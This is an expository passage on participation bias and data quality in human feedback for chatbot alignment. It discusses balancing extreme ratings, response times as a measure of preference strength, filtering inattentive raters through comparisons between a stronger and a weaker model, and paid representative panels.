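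**Balancing extreme ratings** requires no information about individual raters. Guo, Kong and Liu (2025), in *Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings*, assume only that the developer knows the minimum probability that a person will respond, whatever rating they would give. One of their methods finds the lowest and highest true averages that fit the observed ratings, then takes the midpoint.

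For a choice between two answers, the developer only needs a limit on how much less likely one side is to respond than the other. Suppose the developer in the worked example knows that neither side responds at less than two-thirds of the other's rate. The observed 50% then means that the true share for A is between 40% and 60%. Using the midpoint would leave the estimate at 50%, which is 10 points too low. The range is more useful because it shows that either answer could be the more popular one.

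Guo and colleagues tested the method on a hotel dataset with about 97,000 private ratings, roughly half of which the guests had also posted as public reviews. On a seven-point scale, the true average was 5.53, the plain average of the public reviews was 5.75, and the midpoint method gave 5.66. A second method uses the number of people who didn't respond and assumes their ratings were all at one end of the scale or the other. It gave 6.03, which is worse than no correction, probably because most of the silent guests had moderate opinions.

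None of these methods can correct for a group that never responds. Suppose a slider doesn't work with screen readers, so no blind user ever leaves a rating. There are no ratings from blind users to weight more heavily, and giving other users' ratings more weight assumes that blind users want the same things. If 10% of users never respond and 60% of the rest prefer A, the share of all users who prefer A could be anywhere from 54% to 64%. The only remedy is to give the missing group a way to respond, such as a version without the slider.

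### Getting similar information without friction

Developers can learn some of what friction is supposed to reveal from things users already do. For example, someone who copies a reply probably found it useful. But as *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out, satisfied users often don't copy a reply, and some replies are more suited to copying than others. People have more reason to copy a letter to a landlord than good advice about whether to send it.

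**Response times** may show preference intensity. Psychologists have found that people tend to choose faster when they have a stronger preference. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person's leaning wanders at random but drifts toward the option they like better until it reaches a threshold. In the version that *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses, the chance of choosing each answer follows the Bradley-Terry formula. If d is the difference in how much the person values the two answers, the average time to choose is proportional to

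tanh(d/2) / d.

When d is 3, people choose the better answer 95% of the time, and when d is 6, they choose it 99.8% of the time. Using choices alone, a developer would need many votes to tell these cases apart, but the average response time is 45% shorter when d is 6. Response times could therefore help where choices are least informative, as with the corrected typo and the removed medical advice. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also finds that response times add the most when preferences are strong, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that response times improved predictions of which images people prefer.

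Results for chatbot answers are less encouraging. Kaufmann and colleagues tested several signs of preference intensity on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for each pair of answers. Response times didn't help, perhaps because the recorded time included writing justifications. Annotators' own ratings of a preference as slight or clear raised the score on RewardBench 2 by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points, but agreement is an imperfect sign of intensity because four people can all slightly prefer the same answer.

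Outside a paid task, a quick response is also ambiguous, because it may come from someone with a strong preference or someone who didn't read the answers. Adding a delay makes response times even harder to interpret. If the buttons stay inactive for ten seconds, everyone who would have decided sooner will appear to take about ten, and the developer can no longer use their response times to compare how strong their preferences are. A developer that wants to use response times should therefore avoid delays.

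**Comparing a stronger model with a weaker one** can reveal careless raters. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose taking the two answers in side-by-side comparisons from different models. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η, from 0 to 1, picks it with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

With μ = 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model's answer in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and someone who chooses at random does so in about 25. Fifty comparisons are therefore enough to tell most attentive users from random ones. After five comparisons, the expected numbers are 3.7 and 2.5, which are too close to distinguish the two groups, so the method works only for people who vote often.

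Cai and Li tested filtering out inattentive users in a simulation with 400 users who each made 50 comparisons. They dropped the 20% who seemed least attentive and trained a small model on the other users' choices. In four tests, this raised its win rate against the untrained model by 1 to 6 percentage points. Filtering made no difference when both answers came from the same model. Filtering out too many users made the results worse because it left too little data.

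The simulated users all had the same taste, which came from a single reward model. Real users may sincerely prefer the weaker model because its answers are shorter or plainer, and the method would mistake them for careless users. Filtering them out would then create another selection effect. Cai and Li suggest grouping users who ask about similar things, but people can ask for the same recipe and still want different answers. The method requires no extra effort from raters, but it shows them some worse answers.

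**A paid representative panel** deals with selection most directly. The developer invites a random sample of users and pays them to judge a fixed set of comparisons. With 1,000 people, the sampling error on each question is about 1.5 points. Because everyone answers many questions, the developer can also see which users have which preferences.

Paid panel members can't judge everything about an answer to someone else's request, though. They can say which letter to a landlord reads better, but only the tenant knows whether it mentions the right boiler. For questions like that, the developer could ask panel members about their own recent conversations, if they agree to share them.

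Inviting people at random also doesn't guarantee a representative panel. The Norwegian agency drew its sample from a register of the whole population, had good contact details for almost everyone and sent several reminders, but more than half of the people it invited didn't complete the survey. A chatbot company will usually have only an email address. It should therefore record who declines, and treat a panel that 20% of people agreed to join as a better sample than the thumbs button provides, but one that may still be unrepresentative.
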